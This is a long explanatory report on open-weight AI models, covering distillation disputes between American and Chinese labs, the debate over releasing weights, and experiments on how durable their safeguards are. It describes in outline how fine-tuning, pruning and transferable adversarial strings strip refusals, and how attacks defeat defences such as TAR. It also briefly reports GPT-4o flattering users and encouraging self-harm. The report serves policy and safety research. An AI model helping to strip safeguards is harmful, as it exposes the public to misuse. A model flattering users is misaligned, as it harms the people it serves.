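Replicating is easier than inventing, because a competitor's success shows that it is possible. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and described its design only in outline. Within seven months, academics had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It used roughly half the compute and scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

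But even a company that understood a new technique on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn the same things from other companies' products. Leaders can copy too, and open releases make this easy, as OpenAI's use of YaRN shows. Ho doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

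### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation looks more promising for the smaller company because it helps whoever is behind. DeepSeek demonstrated distillation by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, produced largely with R1. The table, based on Epoch AI's figures, shows how much of R1's ability the smaller models picked up.

| Model | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
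|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model still solves most of the MATH problems, but it does little better than guessing on the science questions, which have four options each. Distillation into a small model preserves a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge. On MATH alone, distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. Across a wide range of abilities, Ho puts the saving at several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The evidence for that estimate is thin. Part of it is Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained.

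Distillation has also become the subject of a dispute between American labs and Chinese companies. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
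|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |

Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give DeepSeek examples for training a reasoning model. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed the requests using IP addresses, request metadata and clues about infrastructure. The metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

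More accusations followed. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of over 151 million for May to July. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

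The American government went further than the labs. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to its own technology. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's more specific argument. The ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use,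 including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard.

Distillation is common, as Anthropic acknowledges. But labs usually distill their own models, whereas Anthropic objects that competitors used false accounts to get around its terms. In its argument, the ministry doesn't address whether that happened. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to take seriously, but the company has published no underlying data, competes with the companies it accuses, and has long supported the export controls it uses these findings to justify.

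The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is much harder to support. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before either model came out, so those two can only have contributed to later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

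The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much each company could have gained from Claude. Ho assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distill R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax's 13 million would total 130 billion, enough to improve its post-training considerably. So Claude's answers may explain much about MiniMax's coding models but little about DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek took much more from other labs or had many exchanges with Claude that Anthropic didn't detect.

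Distillation copies a capability without revealing the technique behind it. A company can train on Claude's answers until its own model codes nearly as well, and still not know how Anthropic trained Claude. Closed labs also have some control over the lag, since outsiders can't distill a model that a lab hasn't released. Even when access is easy, imitation has limits. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company that wants to match the leaders still has to pay for.

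Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't keep up at the frontier. Ho also expects the gap between American and Chinese labs to stay at least as wide for two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty making chips. This is more an informed guess than a measurement.

### How secrecy changes the apparent order

Closed labs publish less than they used to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying by six months the generative AI papers it considered strategic. DeepMind had delayed disclosure before, when it kept its Gopher model private for about a year.

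Such delays bias publication dates towards open groups, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Suppose a closed lab gets a technique working at time t₁ and publishes it after a wait of w₁, while an open group gets it working at t₂ and publishes after w₂. Going by publication dates, the open group's lead is

(t₁ + w₁) − (t₂ + w₂) = (t₁ − t₂) + (w₁ − w₂).

If the lab had the technique four months before the open group but waited six months to publish, while the open group waited one, the formula gives −4 + 5 = 1. By publication date, the open group appears to have been first by a month.

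Two real cases show the effect:

| | Protein prediction | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lab announces a working system | 30 November 2020 (DeepMind) | 12 September 2024 (OpenAI) |
| Others publish a full method | 15 July 2021 (RoseTTAFold) | January 2025 (DeepSeek) |
| Closed lab publishes its full method | 15 July 2021 | Not published |
| First by publication | A tie | DeepSeek |
| First by announcement | DeepMind, by about seven months | OpenAI, by about four months |

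Even announcement dates are later than the dates when techniques first worked. DeepMind had entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind prediction contest in the summer of 2020, so the program was working by then, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before showing it to anyone. Ho also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a month after R1. If the rumour is true, Anthropic had the technique by October 2024, and a history based on release dates places it after DeepSeek even though it may have had the technique first.

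Open-weight companies also withhold some of their work. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. The best open-weight model is therefore not always the best that these companies can build, and some of the gap reflects business decisions rather than a shortage of chips or ideas.

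## The arguments for and against releasing weights

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider how strangers, as well as competitors, will use them. Both sides of the debate largely agree that once the weights are published, anyone can copy the model, alter it and run it unobserved, and the developer can't take it back. They disagree about how much this adds to the harm people could already do, and about what everyone would lose if developers withheld weights.

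### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. A language model that can describe a deadly virus, for example, may add little risk if an encyclopedia contains the same description. The paper assesses marginal risk in six steps adapted from threat modelling, a routine practice in computer security. The table applies these steps to one threat, the use of AI to find exploitable flaws in software, and gives the paper's answers from early 2024.

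| Step | What the analyst does | Answer for automated flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | Estimates the danger without open-weight models | Attackers already had automated tools, and one good flaw is enough for an attack |
| 3. Existing defences | Lists what protects people now | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same tools in defenders' hands |
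| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for evidence that open weights add danger | No known case of attackers succeeding this way |
| 5. New defences | Considers how defenders could respond | Defenders can use models too, and know their own systems better |
| 6. Assumptions | States what the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

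Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that conclusion is now out of date because the assumptions in step 6 have become doubtful. When two closed models appeared in April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. The best open-weight models that summer were only four to seven months behind the best closed models. An analyst repeating the analysis today would need new evidence for steps 4 and 5.

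Even in 2024, the same steps led to the opposite conclusion about another threat, fake sexual images of real people. People could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise could then run the fine-tuned model on a laptop or phone. Few defences looked promising. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether open weights are dangerous without naming a threat.

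The result also depends on what a release is compared with. It may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine and very little to what they can do with a closed model, whose safeguards sometimes fail too. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps in their method. The risks are therefore unproven, but they may still be large. The researchers acknowledged that their method covers only known threats and doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so a low marginal risk doesn't settle whether a developer should release a model.

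### Small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues point out that several releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds an acceptable amount. This can happen because each release is compared with what people can already do, including with previously published models.

Suppose a government accepts any release that raises the risk of some kind of attack by no more than 10%. After five releases that each add exactly 10%, the risk is

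1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

times what it was at the start. It has risen by 61%, although every release obeyed the rule. After ten releases it would have risen by 159%. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure the risk of an attack this precisely.

The calculation also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by about 9% after each release, it would return to its starting level every time. Risk therefore accumulates when releases come faster than defences improve. Evaluators could detect this by comparing every new model with what was available on a fixed date, instead of with the previous month's releases. The developer of the fifth model might correctly object that its release added no more than the first did.

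A similar problem affects the argument that restriction is pointless because someone else will soon release an equivalent model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied this reasoning to the dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos. The argument may be correct about any one company's decision. But if every company reasons this way, they will all release their models, making their predictions about each other come true.

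### The case for release

Supporters of release argue that closed developers should not be the only people who can examine their models. Kapoor and colleagues note that outsiders, including members of the groups a technology harms most, have repeatedly found problems that its developers missed. With the weights, a researcher or journalist can investigate a model without the company's permission. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed labs regularly retire old models.

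Releasing weights directly benefits safety researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier. AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, also uses them in some of its research.

Another argument for release is that it gives more people good tools to defend themselves. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Defenders also don't need a lab's approval to use one. Anthropic restricted Mythos to a small group of companies through Project Glasswing, as O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch May 2026* (2026) describes, so organisations outside the group couldn't use it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*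 calls the current approach to restriction excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run.

The broadest argument for release is about power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do, while people who hold a model's weights can make different choices. Having a variety of models may also make society more resilient, since a flaw in one model does more damage if thousands of products depend on it. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, add that popular open models influence which languages software supports and which countries' companies set technical defaults.

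Releasing weights spreads power only to a limited extent. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Publishing the weights spared everyone else that expense, but people who build on them still depend on a large company to pay for the next model. Release also does little to change how few firms supply chips and computing.

### What researchers do with weights

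Most people in the debate accept that open models help research, but there was little evidence of how. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for that evidence in published papers. The team chose eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, and for each took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used the models in ways that required the weights. The team recorded what the researchers had done and supported each entry with a quotation.

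| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pre-training on large amounts of new data | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing computer hardware | 1% | No |

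For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found that 129 used them. All 129 relied on prompting, the eighth use, which doesn't require weights. The team had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's API. At the time of the study, that service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and showed users a few measures of progress but none of the model's internals. A company can also change the terms of its service, as OpenAI did when it halved the data limit during the study.

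Some of the work directly concerns safety. Researchers in Singapore identified layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to safe behaviour, and edited them to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Another team used a model's weights to craft images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time, exposing a weakness that attackers could also exploit. The sample also includes work on efficiency, such as FlashAttention, which academics invented and tried on GPT-2. At least seven other papers in the sample then used it. This supports the idea that releasing weights helps outsiders invent techniques.

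Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted open models, so the 67% is a share of research that needs weights, not of all AI research. Citations are the study's only measure of how valuable the research was. University researchers contributed to 87% of the papers, but they also publish more readily than companies do.

Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights, far fewer than today's largest. Much of this research could therefore continue if developers withheld only their most dangerous models. Supporters of restriction suggest giving vetted researchers supervised, deeper access to the withheld models. That might work, but the study found that closed labs offered very little such access and had a reason not to offer more, since they wanted to protect their trade secrets.

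### The case for restriction

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agree that open-source software has done far more good than harm, as had most AI releases up to 2023. They argue that the comparison with software will not hold for some more capable models. When a volunteer finds a bug in an ordinary program, someone can usually fix it and release a new version. Flaws in a model take longer to understand, and the fix may not work. People who want to exploit a flaw also have good reason to keep the old version.

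The main objection to releasing weights is that it can't be undone. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights were public and downloaded over 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this would stop many casual users, but it wouldn't stop anyone who had already saved a copy.

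Released weights cannot be recalled, which gives a cautious developer a reason to wait even when the danger is uncertain. A developer that waits can still release the model later. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend withholding some models "at least initially", until safeguards or society's defences improve. But people go without the benefits in the meantime, and a temporary restriction can become permanent if nobody has to justify it.

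The next objection is that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. Seger and colleagues report that users could disable the one supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Refusals that developers train into the weights take more effort to remove, but later experiments have confirmed that fine-tuning can undo them. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities, although that requires suitable data and more skill.

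Publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards of other models. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that made these models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen. Supporters of release can fairly reply that this outside inspection was useful, since the labs learned about a flaw they needed to fix. The closed labs could then change their models, but the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded stayed as they were.

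The most worrying objection may be that every later improvement in technique can be applied to weights that are already out. Toner warns in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that new techniques could suddenly make such models much better at hacking. Harmless improvements of this kind have already happened. Volunteers lengthened LLaMA's context window months after Meta had finished with the model, and DeepSeek taught several of Alibaba's published Qwen2.5 models to reason by fine-tuning them on R1's answers. Before release, evaluators can try fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes, as Seger and colleagues recommend, but they can't try a method that nobody has invented. A closed lab can test its model again when a new method appears, and withdraw it if necessary.

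These objections are stronger for more capable models. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms. But AISI now writes that publishing the weights of highly cyber-capable models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Publishing weights and publishing methods

"Open release" can mean publishing several different things, and they help different people:

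| What the developer publishes | What others can do with it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the model's design | Run the model and fine-tune it | Enough chips to run it |
| Code for running the model | Save some programming | The weights |
| Training code | Train a similar model | Data and a great deal of compute |
| A description of a method | Try the method on other models | Anything from a chat window to a data centre |

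Withholding the code for running a model provides little protection because other programmers, or even a chatbot, can easily write it, as Seger and colleagues note. Withholding the weights makes a much bigger difference. Meta had published code for LLaMA, but the burst of activity described in Sernau's memo began only after the weights leaked.

Publishing a method is also irreversible, and in one respect a method can spread further than weights, because people can apply a good one to many models. The danger depends on the resources needed to use it. A method for large-scale reinforcement learning mainly helps companies that already have thousands of chips, while a prompting trick immediately helps everyone, including people who only have access to a closed model.

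Sharing some methods reduces risk. For example, a company that explains how it removed dangerous material from its training data helps others do the same without releasing a new model. Casper and colleagues want more openness about research, safety methods and evaluations, as well as weights. But many open-weight companies publish their weights and say little about their data. This gives outsiders the part most useful for misuse and withholds information they need to check why the model behaves as it does.

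### A head start for defenders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how dangerous abilities spread. They write a model's performance p as

p = f(i),

where i is the money spent on computing power for training. Better chips and algorithms raise f over time, which has two effects. Reaching a given performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it, and a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a new ability first, harmful or not. Smaller companies reach it later, and individuals last.

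Pilz and colleagues cite one company's claim that it could match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, an ability that cost $100 million to create would cost $10,000 to reproduce after eight years. Publishing the weights removes that wait, because people only have to pay to run the model. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people the "critical period", and want developers to be careful about shortening it.

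Toner calls this time the "adaptation buffer". Toner doubts that governments could indefinitely keep a dangerous ability from spreading, because it keeps getting cheaper. To illustrate, Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also hinders beneficial uses.

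Toner still favours keeping the most advanced models closed for some months or years, provided people use the time to prepare. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, or help power and water companies improve their computer security. Better forecasting would also give defenders more time, since they could start before a dangerous model exists.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time only if somebody notices the danger and acts on it. Suppose open-weight models reach a dangerous ability seven months after closed ones. If the lab with the closed model takes two months to discover the ability and defenders then need six to prepare, they will finish a month late. Without rigorous testing, a lab may learn of an ability only after the public has started using the model.

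The events of 2026 tested this argument. Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos early and restricted access in April. Within weeks OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale, and O'Reilly reported that some people were calling it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all", though OpenAI could at least monitor its customers. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Defenders therefore had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of those weights.

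They seem to have used that time unevenly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says that Mythos and similar models helped people find security flaws much faster, but not fix them faster. In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. The delay may still have helped, but a longer one would also have been partly wasted.

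In some fields, a head start may not be enough for defence, even if it is used well. Pilz and colleagues point out that an excellent model for predicting protein structures might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Where attack is much easier than defence, the head start is more useful for controlling what an attacker needs besides the model, such as laboratory equipment.

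### What changes if open groups come first

Most of these arguments depend on whether open groups reach a new capability before closed labs or some months after them:

| Argument | Open groups follow by months | Open groups come first |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | The release removes monitoring and safeguards from an ability that closed labs already have | The release may add the ability itself |
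| Accumulation | Closed models give some idea of how large the next addition will be | The next addition is harder to foresee |
| Outside inspection and research | Outsiders study something slightly behind the best | Outsiders can study the newest models immediately |
| Concentration of power | Release shortens the time that a few labs have an ability to themselves | The labs have less exclusive power, and restrictions could give them more |
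| Irreversibility | Problems may show up in closed models, which labs can withdraw | The first sign of a problem may come after release |
| Head start | At most as long as the lag | None, unless the developer delays publication or someone forecasts the danger |

Inventing a technique first doesn't guarantee having the resulting capability first. When volunteers publish a new training method, closed labs can use it too, and may get more out of it because they have more compute. The labs would then still have the strongest model, and defenders would still have some warning about what the method can do at full scale. But the method could also improve every suitable open-weight model already in circulation, possibly within days. Open invention therefore makes past releases riskier, even when it doesn't narrow the gap between the best open and closed models. If a closed lab invents the method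 and keeps it secret, the older models don't benefit until someone else works it out.

Restricting weights doesn't stop volunteers from inventing methods, but it limits the models they can use them on. For example, bloc97 posted a formula for longer contexts on Reddit, but nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to alter GPT-4. This weakens the argument that restriction is futile because new methods will appear in the open anyway. However, withholding a model's weights achieves little if equally capable weights are already public or soon will be. Whether they are depends on how far open-weight companies trail closed ones and how many of them keep publishing, not on who invented the methods.

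## Experiments on safeguards in downloadable models

People who download a model can run it without separate screening programs, leaving only the safeguards in the weights, which they can also change. Experiments since 2023 have found that removing refusals takes very little work. Restoring knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data takes more, but in the cases studied so far, the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

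### Removing refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after pre-training, when it has already absorbed any dangerous knowledge in its training data. Refusal training makes the model less likely to use that knowledge but doesn't delete it.

In 2023 and 2024, several teams found that a few steps of fine-tuning, each a single update of the weights, could undo refusal training. Others did the same by removing some of the model's neurons. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) review these findings in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and note that the same weakness affected closed models whose developers sold fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken refusals by accident.

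Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on the MMLU-Pro exam by more than 10%. They set this limit because crude tampering can ruin a model, and a model that agrees to everything but gets most things wrong is of little use to an attacker. Without the limit, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

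The team scored answers to harmful questions from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no extra defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 examples. Because a convincing answer can still be wrong, these scores are better evidence that a model will comply with harmful requests than that its answers are dangerous.

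The largest open-weight models now have about 40 times as many weights as that Llama model. Concordia AI and Z.ai, which itself publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that people can strip the safeguards from such models. They add that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so this risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. However, only one group has to do this, since, as they also point out, it can then pass the altered model on to many others.

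### Training a model to resist tampering

One response is to make the safeguard harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known attempt, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. It does this by pushing the model's internal representations of dangerous material towards random numbers.

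The developer then rehearses the attack. In each of 750 rounds, a program simulates fine-tuning the model on dangerous material for 64 steps and measures how much knowledge has come back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · K(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. H is averaged over several attacks and is low if the attacked model still does badly on the dangerous subject. K is low if the model still does well on everything else before an attack. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.

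The choice of H mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded a high error after the attack, the model developed a defence that made the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps but didn't last. Rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over many possible next words worked better.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which lasted 500 steps. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for dangerous information directly. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table gives the biology results, including those for RMU, an earlier unlearning method.

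| Defence | Biosecurity questions before attack | Average after attacks | Other subjects, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR did far better than RMU after the attacks, but it lowered the model's scores in other subjects by more than 12 percentage points. It was also much less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

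The average after 26 attacks is also a poor guide to security, because an attacker can try several and keep the best result. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the model that TAR's developers had released, running each five times with different random seeds. According to the original paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five new runs scored over 60%, not far below the undefended model.

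If an attack works in 30% of independent attempts, at least one of five attempts will work about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). So a defence that blocks most single attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying.

RepNoise, another defence, which replaces harmful representations with noise, had the same problem. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reran the test with the training examples in random order. In two of the settings they tried, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the defence.

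The first released version of TAR scored 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, without any fine-tuning. This meant the model still had much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. TAR's developers then found that some biology material had contaminated their training data and released a corrected version.

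The corrected version passed the chat-format test but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on school mathematics problems was 5%, down from 74% before TAR. It also complied with more harmful requests in other areas than the original model did. Few companies would want to release a model with these side effects.

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had stopped some attacks by making the first few steps of the attacker's training so unstable that they damaged the model. A small change to the training schedule avoided this. TAR hadn't removed the knowledge from the model.

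TAR still has value despite these results. Its developers had tested it more thoroughly than most earlier defences, and they had reported that some attacks using LoRA, the low-compute fine-tuning method, succeeded. But their durability claim has shrunk from 5,000 fine-tuning steps, in an earlier claim quoted by Qi and colleagues, to hundreds in the current version of the TAR paper.

Newer defences have done no better against strong attacks. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them, including TAR, to each of three models with 8 billion weights. None withstood the full set of attacks without badly damaging the model. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. In that test, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like this might therefore help a business that fine-tunes a model on its own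 documents without noticing that a few are harmful.

Casper and colleagues say that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps.

Attackers may not need to fine-tune a model to bypass its safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that get around recent defences without further training. They work because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. The paper also proposes an additional defence that makes these attacks less successful. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of a safeguard.

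### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

If the problem is that dangerous knowledge remains in the model, developers can instead keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after removing material related to biological weapons from the data. EleutherAI, the former volunteer group, ran the project with AISI and researchers at Oxford. Several companies had also mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked, so the published record can't show who first used the method successfully.

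The filter had two stages. The first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents did not and were kept without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or discard. This added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document.

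The researchers trained each model, which had 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, but the researchers found no noticeable loss on tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. To better measure what a model didn't know, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a separate test in which the model never saw the options together.

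To see how long the ignorance would last, they fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents, most of them biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. This came to about 305 million tokens, counting repeats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing defences. One of those was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. The two defences fail in different situations:

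| What happens to the model | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Holds much longer | Fails much sooner |
| The prompt contains the relevant information | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and information in the prompt together | Fails | Fails |

The third row shows filtering's main weakness. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the summary with the answer, the filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason. A model that can search the web could find such material itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search without the model, so the model's help might be limited. But experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether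 large models with expertise in a subject also search better than those without it.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering covered this weakness until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood both at once.

Teaching the models false information in addition to filtering didn't work well either. The team had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training data. The models were no safer than with filtering alone, and in many cases they did better on the biology questions than before. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

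### How much the extra resistance is worth

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the data used to train the model. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, gives

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would take about nine hours to reverse the safeguard. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the hardware time that O'Brien's team reported to estimate that it would take about ten hours on one of Nvidia's faster H200 chips and cost around $50.

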